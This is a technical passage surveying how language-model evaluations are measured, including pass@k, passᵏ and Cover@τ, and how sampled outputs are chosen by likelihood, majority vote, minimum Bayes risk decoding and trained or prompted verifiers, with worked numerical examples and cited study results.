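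They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained one as k grew, and sometimes overtook it. By CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every k up to 1,024. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared too late to be in the base model's training data. The gap was much less clear on two easier sets, where the base model found valid solutions within a few attempts. On AIME, many of the base model's successes at large k were therefore right answers with flawed reasoning, although Yue and colleagues found valid reasoning in some rare successes that they checked by hand.

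The measure depends heavily on the judge, whose errors matter more as k grows. Suppose a large sample contains ten right answers, all with flawed reasoning, and the judge wrongly accepts flawed reasoning 5% of the time. With one judgment per solution, the chance that it accepts at least one of the ten is 40%. With three independent judgments, the chance is 79% if any favourable judgment is enough and 0.1% if all three must be favourable. Requiring all three also rejects more valid solutions, because a judge that recognises valid reasoning 90% of the time does so three times in a row only 73% of the time. One model's repeated judgments of the same text are probably not independent, so the two rules will differ less in practice.

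### Requiring a minimum share of correct samples

Instead of judging the reasoning, an evaluator can require the model to be right more often. Dragoi and colleagues define Cover@τ as the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ:

Cover@τ = (number of problems with p ≥ τ) / (number of problems)

They describe a low τ as measuring breadth and a high τ as measuring depth. Suppose model A solves every problem half the time, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At τ = 0.2, A scores 100% and B scores 50%. At τ = 0.8, A scores 0% and B still scores 50%.

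Dragoi and colleagues also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) × Cover@τ dτ

When k is 1, every threshold has the same weight. Thresholds below 0.01 have 63% of the weight when k is 100 and nearly all of it when k is 1,000. With 1,000 attempts, a problem the model solves 2% of the time counts almost as much as one it always solves.

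The choice of threshold τ can change which model looks better. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 14.9% at τ = 0.2 and 1.1% at τ = 0.8. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, it scored 22.7% and 12.0%. Training with GSPO, a variant of GRPO, gave a lower score than GRPO at τ = 0.2 (20.3%) but a higher one at τ = 0.8 (15.4%).

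The threshold has to be above the guessing rate. On four-option questions, a random guesser has a success rate of 0.25, so it scores 100% at τ = 0.2. Higher thresholds quickly exclude guessers. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that in ten attempts at a five-option question, a guesser is right at least once 89% of the time, but six or more times only 0.6% of the time.

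Beyond that, the threshold is a convention. The evaluation organisation METR measures how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to 50%, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). A bank might need 99%, while a mathematician with a proof checker might accept 1%.

### Estimating the success rate with an interval

Evaluators never observe p itself, only successes and failures. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of p. They start from a uniform prior, which treats all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely before testing. After c successes in n attempts, p has a beta distribution with parameters c + 1 and n − c + 1, and its mean is

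(c + 1) / (n + 2)

For two successes in 100 attempts, the mean is 2.9%, and p lies between 0.6% and 7.0% with 95% probability. This interval includes the guessing rate for 30 possible answers (3.3%) but not the rate for 1,000 (0.1%).

The method also gives a sensible result when every attempt fails. In that case, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* points out, the usual standard error formula gives zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. For each FrontierMath problem that GPT-5 failed in all 132 attempts, a uniform prior gives a mean of 0.7% and a 95% probability that p is below 2.2%.

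With so few successes, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. A uniform prior gives only a 1% chance that the success rate p is below 0.01, but hard benchmarks contain many problems with success rates that low. Hariri and colleagues also allow priors based on related models, such as an earlier version of the model being tested.

The method extends to more than two outcomes, so an evaluator could combine it with a check of the reasoning. Suppose ten samples include one right answer with valid reasoning, two right answers with flawed reasoning and seven wrong answers. With these three categories, and only the first counted as a success, the estimated success rate is (1 + 1) / (10 + 3), or about 15%.

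For a whole benchmark, Hariri and colleagues average the estimates over the questions. With a uniform prior, the resulting score always ranks models in the same order as their average accuracy, so it measures the same thing as pass@1. They also recommend declaring no winner when two models' intervals overlap.

In a test of eleven models on problems from HMMT, another mathematics competition, their method settled on the final ranking after about 44 attempts per problem on average, compared with about 70 for pass@k. But they defined the final ranking by average accuracy after 80 attempts, which favours a method that estimates average accuracy. Pass@k measures something else, so it can rank the models differently even with unlimited data.

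These intervals also apply only to the questions in the test. A claim about a whole type of problem must account for how much the result could change with a different choice of questions. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* illustrates this with 20 simulated tasks and 20 attempts at each. The standard error of the average is 7.3 percentage points for the wider population of tasks, but treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks would give 2.5.

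### Success on every attempt

Some users need a model to succeed on every attempt, which is what passᵏ measures. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced this measure along with an unbiased estimator. For c successes in n attempts, the estimate is

passᵏ ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If a model succeeds in eight of ten attempts, its estimated pass⁵, the chance that five attempts all succeed, is 56/252, or 22%. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded in 61% of its attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass⁸ was 25%, according to *Beyond pass@1*.

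Current models can rank differently depending on the measure. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| | Pass@1 | Solved at least once in 20 (pass@20) | Solved all 20 times (pass²⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
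| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |

Claude Opus 5 scores higher than Kimi-K3 on pass@1 and pass²⁰ but lower on pass@20. GPT-5.4 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra on pass@1 and pass@20, but the number of tasks solved on every attempt was 80% higher for GPT-6 Astra.

The last column is the share of tasks that the model solved in all 20 attempts. Li and colleagues report higher values of pass²⁰ for three of these models, including 17.6% for Kimi-K3, because they raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task solved 19 times then counts as 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, instead of zero. This method overestimates passᵏ on average.

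When failures are concentrated on particular tasks, as they are for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, a company can learn which tasks to give to people instead. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft US guidance on testing, makes this argument. It treats capability and reliability as separate, so a highly capable system can be unreliable. On this view, a low passᵏ is a reason not to let an agent work alone but does not show that the agent lacks the ability.

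A model can also be consistent without being competent. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts at each of 18 tasks of one type. Its pass@3 and pass³ were both zero, so there was no gap between them.

### Conditions for having an ability

These measures suggest four conditions for counting a rare success as an ability. The success rate should be better than chance, a success should be achievable with the available resources, the model should reach it by valid means, and someone should be able to tell it from the failures. Any claim of ability must meet the first condition, but how much the others matter depends on the claim's purpose.

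Requiring a model to beat chance rules out random guessing without anyone having to judge the model's reasoning. Kimi-K3's occasional successes on the business tasks easily meet this condition, because those tasks take between four and nine actions on average, depending on the type of business, and any wrong or extra change to the records counts as a failure. But the condition is too easy to meet when a task is hard to guess. A model that wrote a working 200-line program once in a billion attempts would meet it. The condition can also be too strict, because a model with a firm misconception may score below chance on a multiple-choice question that it would answer correctly after a small change to the prompt.

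A limit on cost excludes the one-in-a-billion program. In the RARE case, the first success takes 50 attempts on average. At CWE-bench's prices per attempt, this would cost about $194 with GPT-6 Astra and $2 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, plus the cost of checking. But with this limit, a model could gain an ability because prices fell, and a government could afford attempts that a student could not. Stating the budget as part of the claim, as in "solves this within 50 attempts", largely avoids the problem.

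Valid reasoning matters because it is more likely than a guess or a memorised answer to work on the next problem. But the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and for some purposes its validity makes no difference. A program that breaks into a computer does the same damage whether or not the model understood why it works. Requiring valid reasoning could also lead us to conclude that a reliable model lacks an ability. During training, Wen and colleagues found flawed reasoning in a substantial share of right answers, even on questions that the model nearly always answered correctly. An alternative, in line with the definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, is to change the numbers or wording of a problem and see whether the success rate holds. This takes many samples when successes are rare, since at a success rate of 2% there is a 13% chance that 100 attempts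 at a new version would all fail.

The argument for requiring a way to pick out successes is that users cannot benefit from a correct output they cannot identify. In the business tasks, 67% of failed attempts looked finished, meaning that the agent had changed some records, its last tool call had returned no error, and it had ended the conversation normally. A company without Li and colleagues' hidden checks could not get the 93.9% that Kimi-K3 achieved over 20 attempts. It also couldn't safely make 20 attempts on live records, whereas Li and colleagues reset the records for each attempt.

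The argument against this condition is that it makes a model's ability depend on something outside the model. A model that occasionally wrote correct proofs would gain the ability to prove theorems when someone built a proof checker. Dangerous abilities may also meet the condition without a special checker, because an attacker who tries 50 break-ins can see which one worked.

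## Choosing among samples by likelihood or by vote

Someone without a checker can still choose among samples using only what the generator provides, mainly the likelihood it assigns to each output and how much the outputs agree with one another.

### Ranking by likelihood

The simplest selection method draws N samples and returns the one with the highest likelihood. Like exact search, it favours short outputs. A ten-token output with a probability of 0.6 per token has a likelihood of 0.006, while a forty-token output with 0.8 per token has a likelihood of 0.00013, even though each of its tokens is more predictable.

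Length normalisation removes this handicap. For an output of m tokens, it replaces the product of the token probabilities with their geometric mean:

exp((1/m) × Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁))

The two outputs now score 0.6 and 0.8, so the longer one ranks first. But the score still measures how predictable a text is, so a familiar wrong answer still has an advantage over an unfamiliar right one. Normalisation can also raise the score of padded text. If the longer output repeated itself for another 40 tokens, each with probability 0.99, its score would rise from 0.8 to 0.89.

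Any selector that returns the single highest-scoring sample is also more likely to encounter a bad output with an extreme score as the number of samples grows. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) describes this problem for stable rank, a score based on the model's internal representation of a response. Accuracy fell as the number of samples grew, whereas a vote benefits from more samples when correct samples agree and errors are spread across different answers.

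### Counting final answers

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the standard way of voting:

1. Prompt the model to write out its reasoning and finish with an answer in a fixed form.
2. Sample a number of responses independently.
3. Extract the final answer from each response and ignore the reasoning.
4. Count the answers and return the most frequent one.

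In one of the paper's examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. With greedy decoding, the model subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled responses reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other first worked out that the second stop was at mile 45.

Counting answers adds up the probability of every route to the same answer. If r is the reasoning and a the final answer, the share of votes for a estimates

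P(a | x) = Σ P(r, a | x) over all r

The most probable answer can therefore differ from the answer in the most probable text. This happens in the DIVIDED case, where voting corrects the error, but not in the RARE case.

Wang and colleagues tried giving more weight to likelier responses from PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, on GSM8K.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 56.5% |
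| Plain vote | 74.4% |
| Vote weighted by likelihood | 59.9% |
| Vote weighted by length-normalised likelihood | 74.1% |
| Highest average normalised likelihood per answer | 22.1% |

Weighting votes by likelihood counts likelihood twice, because likelier responses already turn up more often. With many samples, the weighted vote picks the answer whose responses have the largest sum of squared likelihoods. In the DIVIDED case, that sum is 10 × 0.05² = 0.025 for the correct answer and 0.20² = 0.04 for the main wrong one, so the weighted vote is wrong. Zenn and Geiping also found that probability-weighted votes often do worse. Normalised likelihoods were so similar across responses that weighting by them changed little. The last method in the table averages the scores for each answer instead of adding them, so it ignores how many votes each answer received.

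The same study compared voting with likelihood ranking on an early version of Codex. Ranking improved accuracy as the number of samples grew, but much less than voting did.

Voting and sharpening are closely related. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) proposes raising the total probability of each final answer to a power, instead of the likelihood of each complete output. In the DIVIDED case with 30 minor wrong answers, an exponent of 2 raises the correct answer's share from 50% to 85%, whereas sharpening whole outputs with the same exponent lowered it to 37%. As the exponent grows, the most probable answer's share approaches 100%, so the method chooses the same answer as voting with unlimited samples. The paper reports better results than standard power sampling on mathematics and programming, in a fraction of the running time.

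### The limit of voting

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, proved what happens as the number of votes grows. For a set of M questions with correct answers a₁, …, a_M, voting accuracy tends to

(1/M) × (number of questions i for which aᵢ is the most probable final answer)

On each question, the vote settles on the generator's most probable answer, whether it is right or wrong. How fast this happens depends on δ, the gap in probability between the two leading answers. After n samples, the chance that the runner-up has at least as many votes as the leader is at most

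exp(−nδ²/2)

In the DIVIDED case, δ is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, so after 100 samples the main wrong answer has at most a 1.1% chance of tying or beating the correct one. In the RARE case, a wrong answer leads the correct one by 0.58, so the correct answer's chance of tying or winning after 100 samples is at most about one in 20 million. If the gap is only 0.02, it takes about 15,000 samples for the bound to fall below 5%, although the vote will usually settle sooner.

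Five invented questions show how the limit differs from pass@k. The second is the DIVIDED case and the fifth is the RARE case.

| Question | Correct answer | Leading wrong answer | Vote, unlimited samples | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | right | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | right | 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | right | 97% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.55 | wrong | 99% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.60 | wrong | 18% |
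| Average | 42% | | 60% | 83% |

Voting raises accuracy from 42% with a single sample to at most 60%. Pass@k is 83% after ten attempts and 97% after 100, and it approaches 100% with more. On question 3, an answer can win with well under half the votes if the errors are scattered. On question 4, voting lowers accuracy from 40% with a single sample to almost zero with a large vote.

### When more votes lower accuracy

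Questions like the fourth are common on hard tests. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew at least 64 samples for each GPQA Diamond question from two small models without extended reasoning. A vote among 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. The count of harmed questions includes drops of any size, so a question whose success rate fell from 2% to zero counts as much as the worst case, which fell by 47 points. The largest gain for Qwen was 66 points.

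If we could tell in advance which questions a vote would harm, we could take a single sample for those. Bahuguna calculated that choosing the best number of votes for each question would raise Qwen's score to about 49%, though this is somewhat too high because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number and to score it. The obvious signal is agreement among samples, and Bahuguna tried a rule that accepts the leading answer if at least six of eight samples agree and otherwise takes the full vote. For Qwen, this rule scored 36.8%, practically the same as always voting, with 37% fewer samples. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the leading answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

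The probability of the answer itself did not help either. In a further test on samples that disagreed with the majority, Qwen typically assigned the sample's chosen option odds of more than 700 million to one over the next best. Once the model has written out its reasoning, the final letter is almost certain. This margin was somewhat informative for comparing different questions but not for comparing samples for the same question, and Zenn and Geiping found much the same for likelihood.

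### From early gains to reasoning models

In the first tests of self-consistency, Wang and colleagues used 40 samples and raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K by 17.9 points over greedy decoding. A later version of Codex gained the same amount, from 60.1% to 78.0%. PaLM gained 3.5 points on a set of school science questions, where it already scored 85.2%. UL2-20B, a much weaker model, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. Most of the benefit usually came from the first five or ten samples.

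Voting also helps reasoning models, though it can take a lot of compute. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, report that voting raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 68% to 82%. This took 511 extra responses per question, or about 100 million extra tokens in total.

A correct answer still often loses the vote. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open reasoning models 150 recent competition problems. A majority vote over 16 responses was right 78.4% of the time, while at least one of the 16 was correct 87.7% of the time, so a perfect selector would have added 9.3 percentage points. When the vote was wrong, the responses included a correct answer in only 43% of cases, so no selector could have corrected most of the vote's errors.

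Asking the same model again rarely helped. Ma and Zhang drew eight more responses and replaced the original answer only if enough of them agreed on a different one. When they required seven or eight to agree, the answer never changed. Using a stronger model helped more, but the weaker model's votes were of little use. Pairing the weakest of the three models with either of the others scored lower than a plain vote among the stronger model's eight responses.

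#### Whether reasoning makes errors coincide

Voting works best when errors scatter, and extended reasoning appears to make them scatter less. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this on two Qwen3 models whose extended reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the model's weights. Each answered every question eight times. If n of the answers to a question are wrong, and nₐ of those give the particular wrong answer a, the chance that two wrong answers match is

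Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If three of five wrong answers are the same and the other two are each different, the chance that two wrong answers picked at random match is 6/20, or 30%. On MATH-500, turning reasoning on raised this chance from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The chance rose in all ten comparisons, across two models and five benchmarks. It also rose in all nine comparisons limited to questions that the model often got wrong in both modes, so the effect does not arise merely because reasoning leaves a harder set of errors.

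Yet voting did not become less useful overall, because reasoning also reduced the number of questions on which most samples were wrong. On those questions, the result of the vote depends on how much the wrong answers agree. Such questions averaged 37% of the total without reasoning and 14% with it. Across the study's eight models, voting among eight samples instead of using one removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

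### Votes weighted by confidence

Instead of likelihood, a vote can use a measure of how concentrated the model's predictions were. Fu and colleagues define the confidence at a token as

C = −(1/k) × Σ log P(v) over the k most probable tokens v

C is high when one token dominates, because the others have very low probabilities. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, C is 2.3, and for two at 0.5 each it is 0.7. Each response's vote is weighted by its average C. Filtering is a stricter method that discards all but the most confident responses before the vote. The table shows results for votes among 512 responses, where the filter keeps the 10% with the highest confidence over their last 2,048 tokens.

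| | One sample | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Filtered vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Weighting votes by confidence hardly changed accuracy on its own. If one answer has 60 votes and another has 40, the second wins only if its average weight is more than 1.5 times the first's, and confidence rarely varies that much. Filtering had larger effects, which raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. It lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on HMMT by four points, which Fu and colleagues attribute to high confidence in wrong answers.

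The gains from filtering are less certain than their reported precision implies. Each of these competitions has only 30 problems, and repeating the vote many times does not add more. The 99.9% is also the best result from four filter settings, and the other three scored between 96.9% and 98.1%. A clearer benefit is that a program can stop responses early when their confidence drops. On AIME 2025, this cut GPT-OSS-120B's token count by 84.7% with no loss of accuracy.

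Althoubi also found that weighting does little. Weighted votes were not significantly better than a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. These tests used eight samples and no filtering, so they do not contradict the gains Fu and colleagues found with filtering.

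Better confidence estimates might make weighted voting more useful. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares models with nearly identical pass@1. The model whose training also rewarded accurate confidence consistently gained more from weighted voting than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

### Voting on free text

Two good translations or summaries are rarely identical, so counting exact matches is useless for them. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, an older method from statistics, counts partial agreement instead. It compares every sample with all the others and returns the one that is most similar to the rest on average:

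choose the y that maximises (1/n) × Σ G(y, yⱼ) over the samples y₁, …, yₙ

where G is a measure of similarity. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, show that self-consistency is the special case in which G is 1 if two final answers match and 0 otherwise. If G instead requires the whole texts to match, the method looks for the mode. For programs, G can check whether two of them produce the same results when run.

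Suppose three of five sampled translations are worded differently but have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, and the other two are identical and have a similarity of 0.2 to the first three. Exact matching picks the repeated translation because it occurs twice. If each sample is instead scored by its average similarity to all five, including itself, each of the first three scores (1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2)/5 = 0.60, and the repeated translation scores (1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)/5 = 0.52. Counting partial agreement therefore favors the first three, so a good translation can win even when no two good ones are worded the same.

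The best evidence comes from translation. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, sampled 1,000 German translations of each English sentence and used several similarity measures to choose among them. Professional translators then marked the errors, with 5 points for a major error and 1 for most minor ones.

| | Error score (lower is better) | Average log-likelihood |
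|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.03 | −11.5 |
| Minimum Bayes risk with BLEU | 1.86 | −11.2 |
| Minimum Bayes risk with YiSi | 2.45 | −11.4 |
| Minimum Bayes risk with BLEURT | 1.57 | −18.7 |
| Human translation | 0.39 | −38.0 |

Translations chosen using BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations, were significantly better than those from beam search but much less likely under the model. The human translations were even less likely. In one example from German, beam search translated "mit Ansage" literally as "with announcement", in a sentence with a log-likelihood of −2.8. A human translator wrote "predictably", and that sentence had a log-likelihood of −18.1. From German to English, where beam search already had a low error score of 0.35, BLEURT improved the results only slightly.

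The similarity measure matters, since selecting with YiSi, which compares numerical representations of words, did worse than beam search. Bertsch and colleagues point out that the method inherits its measure's biases. With BLEU it prefers shorter sentences, and with COMET, another neural measure, it makes more errors in names and numbers. Some measures also give a different score when the two texts are swapped. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, therefore score each pair in both directions, and their translation tests suggest that weighting the two scores suitably could improve the selection.

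Comparing all pairs also takes a lot of computation, since 1,000 samples require about a million comparisons. *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the shortfall from the best possible choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. Reducing the shortfall tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many samples. The guarantee concerns the typical judgment of human writers. The method will still choose a mediocre translation that resembles many of the other samples over an excellent one that resembles few.

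## Choosing among samples with a verifier

Voting fails when correct answers are rare among the samples. A verifier checks the content of each output, so it can in principle pick out a correct answer that occurs only once, but in practice it often fails to. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of samples from Llama 3 8B from 100 to 10,000 per problem, coverage of 128 MATH problems (the share with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They chose final answers by vote, by the highest score from a reward model, and by a vote weighted with those scores. The largest improvement in accuracy among these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

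*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the generation-verification gap as coverage minus the accuracy of the selected answers. In this example, the gap grew from 42 to 57 percentage points.

### Why judging can be easier than producing

Finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take years of computation, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. Proofs and puzzle solutions are also often easier to check than to find. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time rarely produces a correct solution, but a checker that applies the rules can verify all ten steps in a single pass.

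Judging an output is no easier than producing it when the output lacks the evidence a judge would need. If the answer to a word problem is just "25", the only way to check it is to solve the problem. To confirm that a program has no security flaws, a reviewer has to rule out every attack, which may be harder than writing the program. A model that judges its own work may also accept an error because of the same misconception that produced it.

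Brown and colleagues read 105 correct answers that Llama 3 8B gave to GSM8K problems, along with the reasoning behind them, and found the reasoning valid in 96. Even on problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time, it was valid in 11 of 15. A good verifier could therefore have used the reasoning as evidence that an answer was right, at least on school-level problems. Wen and colleagues found that base models' rare right answers on AIME more often came with flawed reasoning.

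### Kinds of verifier

| Verifier | Input | Basis of its judgments | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Formal statement and proof | Rules of logic | Accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement |
| Test suite | Program | Chosen inputs and expected outputs | Misses bugs, rejects valid alternatives |
| Outcome verifier | Problem and whole solution | Training on solutions labelled right or wrong | Accepts bad reasoning, misjudges unfamiliar solutions |
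| Step-level reward model | Problem and the steps so far | Training on labelled steps | Rejects unusual steps that would have worked |
| Model that judges in words | Problem, one or more solutions, instructions | General training and a prompt | Favours its own outputs, changes its verdict between runs |

To see how often tests reject valid programs, Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. For 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions, at least one of these solutions failed. Some problems allow several valid outputs, but the tests accept only one. Other tests use inputs that violate the problem statement, such as a zero where the number should be positive.

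#### Trained verifiers

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K and trained some of the first verifiers for mathematics, using GPT-3 models:

1. They trained a generator on the 7,500 training problems, going through the set twice.
2. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem and labelled each by whether its final answer was right.
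3. They trained a second model on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.
4. For each test problem, they sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest estimate.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" trained its generator only briefly because longer training made the samples less varied, which lowered the share of problems the generator solved within 100 guesses. With a verifier of the same size, a 6-billion-parameter generator slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter generator without a verifier.

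*V-STaR* (2024) calls this type of verifier an outcome-supervised reward model because its labels depend only on whether the final answer is correct. A solution that reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning therefore counts as correct during training. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suggest that the verifier often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

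Their verifier made a prediction after every token, which in the end worked better than a single prediction for the whole solution. Step-level reward models (also called process reward models) score a solution after each step. People can label the steps, but it is faster to have a model continue from each step several times and use the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer as the label. If six of eight succeed, the label is 0.75. These labels also depend on how good that model is at continuing, so an unusual but correct step may get a low label.

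#### Models that judge in words

A general language model can judge a solution without special training. The prompt contains the problem, the solution and instructions, and the model usually reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that such judges tend to favour their own outputs and that the order of the candidates can affect their verdicts. Reward models, by contrast, often favour longer responses.

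A plain "yes" or "no" cannot rank two accepted solutions. The search method in *PRISM* therefore uses the logits of the two words as a graded score:

score = exp(s_yes) / (exp(s_yes) + exp(s_no))

With logits of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the score is 0.88. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer-grained scores, repeated evaluations and separate criteria make such judges more accurate, which improves selection on long agent tasks. *V1* (2026) finds that a model is more reliable when it compares two solutions than when it scores each one, because comparing them requires no fixed standard.

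Training can also make a model better at judging answers, and this makes it better at producing them too. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), models trained only to verify their own answers became about as good at solving problems as models trained only to solve them.

### Best-of-N and how far it moves the distribution

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a score. It draws N independent samples, scores each one and returns the sample with the highest score. Let F(y) be the probability that a random sample scores no higher than output y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two outputs have the same score, best-of-N returns y with probability

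Q(y) = F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ

as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If the best output has probability 0.02, this gives 1 − 0.98ᴺ, the same as pass@N.

The formula implies that Q(y) is at most N times the output's original probability P(y). Best-of-100 can therefore raise an output's probability from 0.0001 to at most about 0.01, however good the scorer is.

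To measure how far the whole distribution moves, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(Q(y) / P(y)) over outputs drawn from Q. It is zero if the two distributions are the same. A short calculation gives its largest possible value. Let u be the share of the generator's outputs that score below a given sample. If every output is very improbable and none tie, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of N such values is below u with probability uᴺ, so its density is N × u^(N−1), and the divergence is

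∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) × log(N u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, this is 1.4 for N = 10, 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in N adds at most about 2.3, which is one reason best-of-N outputs stay fairly close to what the generator usually writes.

Earlier papers treated this expression as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. In the RARE case with an exact verifier, the divergence is about 3.0 for N = 100 and can never exceed log 50, or about 3.9, because further samples change nothing once the output is always correct. The bound, however, keeps growing with N. It is close to exact when outputs rarely tie in score and the same output rarely appears twice, as with long texts and a graded score.

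### False acceptances set a ceiling

Suppose a verifier accepts a share t of correct outputs and a share f of wrong ones, and a program keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something. The chance that the accepted output is correct is

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

In the RARE case, p is 0.02. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones, it accepts correct outputs in 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8% of attempts and wrong outputs in 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9%. Only 1.8 / (1.8 + 4.9) = 27% of the accepted outputs are correct. More samples make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but don't change this share.

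| | Accepts 5% of wrong outputs | Accepts 0.1% of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct share of accepted outputs | 27% | 95% |
| Chance of any acceptance in 100 attempts | 99.9% | 85% |
| Chance of returning a correct output within 100 attempts | 27% | 81% |

False rejections matter much less than false acceptances. If the stricter verifier accepted only half of the correct outputs, 91% of its accepted outputs would still be correct, and the user would need roughly twice as many samples.

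The average error rate can also hide a serious mistake. A test suite normally gives the same result each time it runs on the same program. In the RARE case, the main wrong answer makes up 60% of all outputs. If the test suite accepts that answer, at most 3% of the accepted outputs are correct, and sampling and testing would be hardly better than taking the first answer.

#### Weak models and weak tests

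*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. It used the original tests to accept or reject programs, and much larger test suites to check whether the accepted programs were correct. It drew at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

Accepted programs from weaker models failed the larger test suites more often. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution converted every number to an integer but passed because the original tests contained only integers.

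For some weak models, programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so no number of samples would let those models match GPT-4o under those tests. A better test suite would raise this limit. The study used human-written tests and models that are now old, so its exact figures don't carry over to current systems.

Stroebl and colleagues then assigned each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty. When the penalty was 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models whose curves they compared, even with no penalty for making more attempts.

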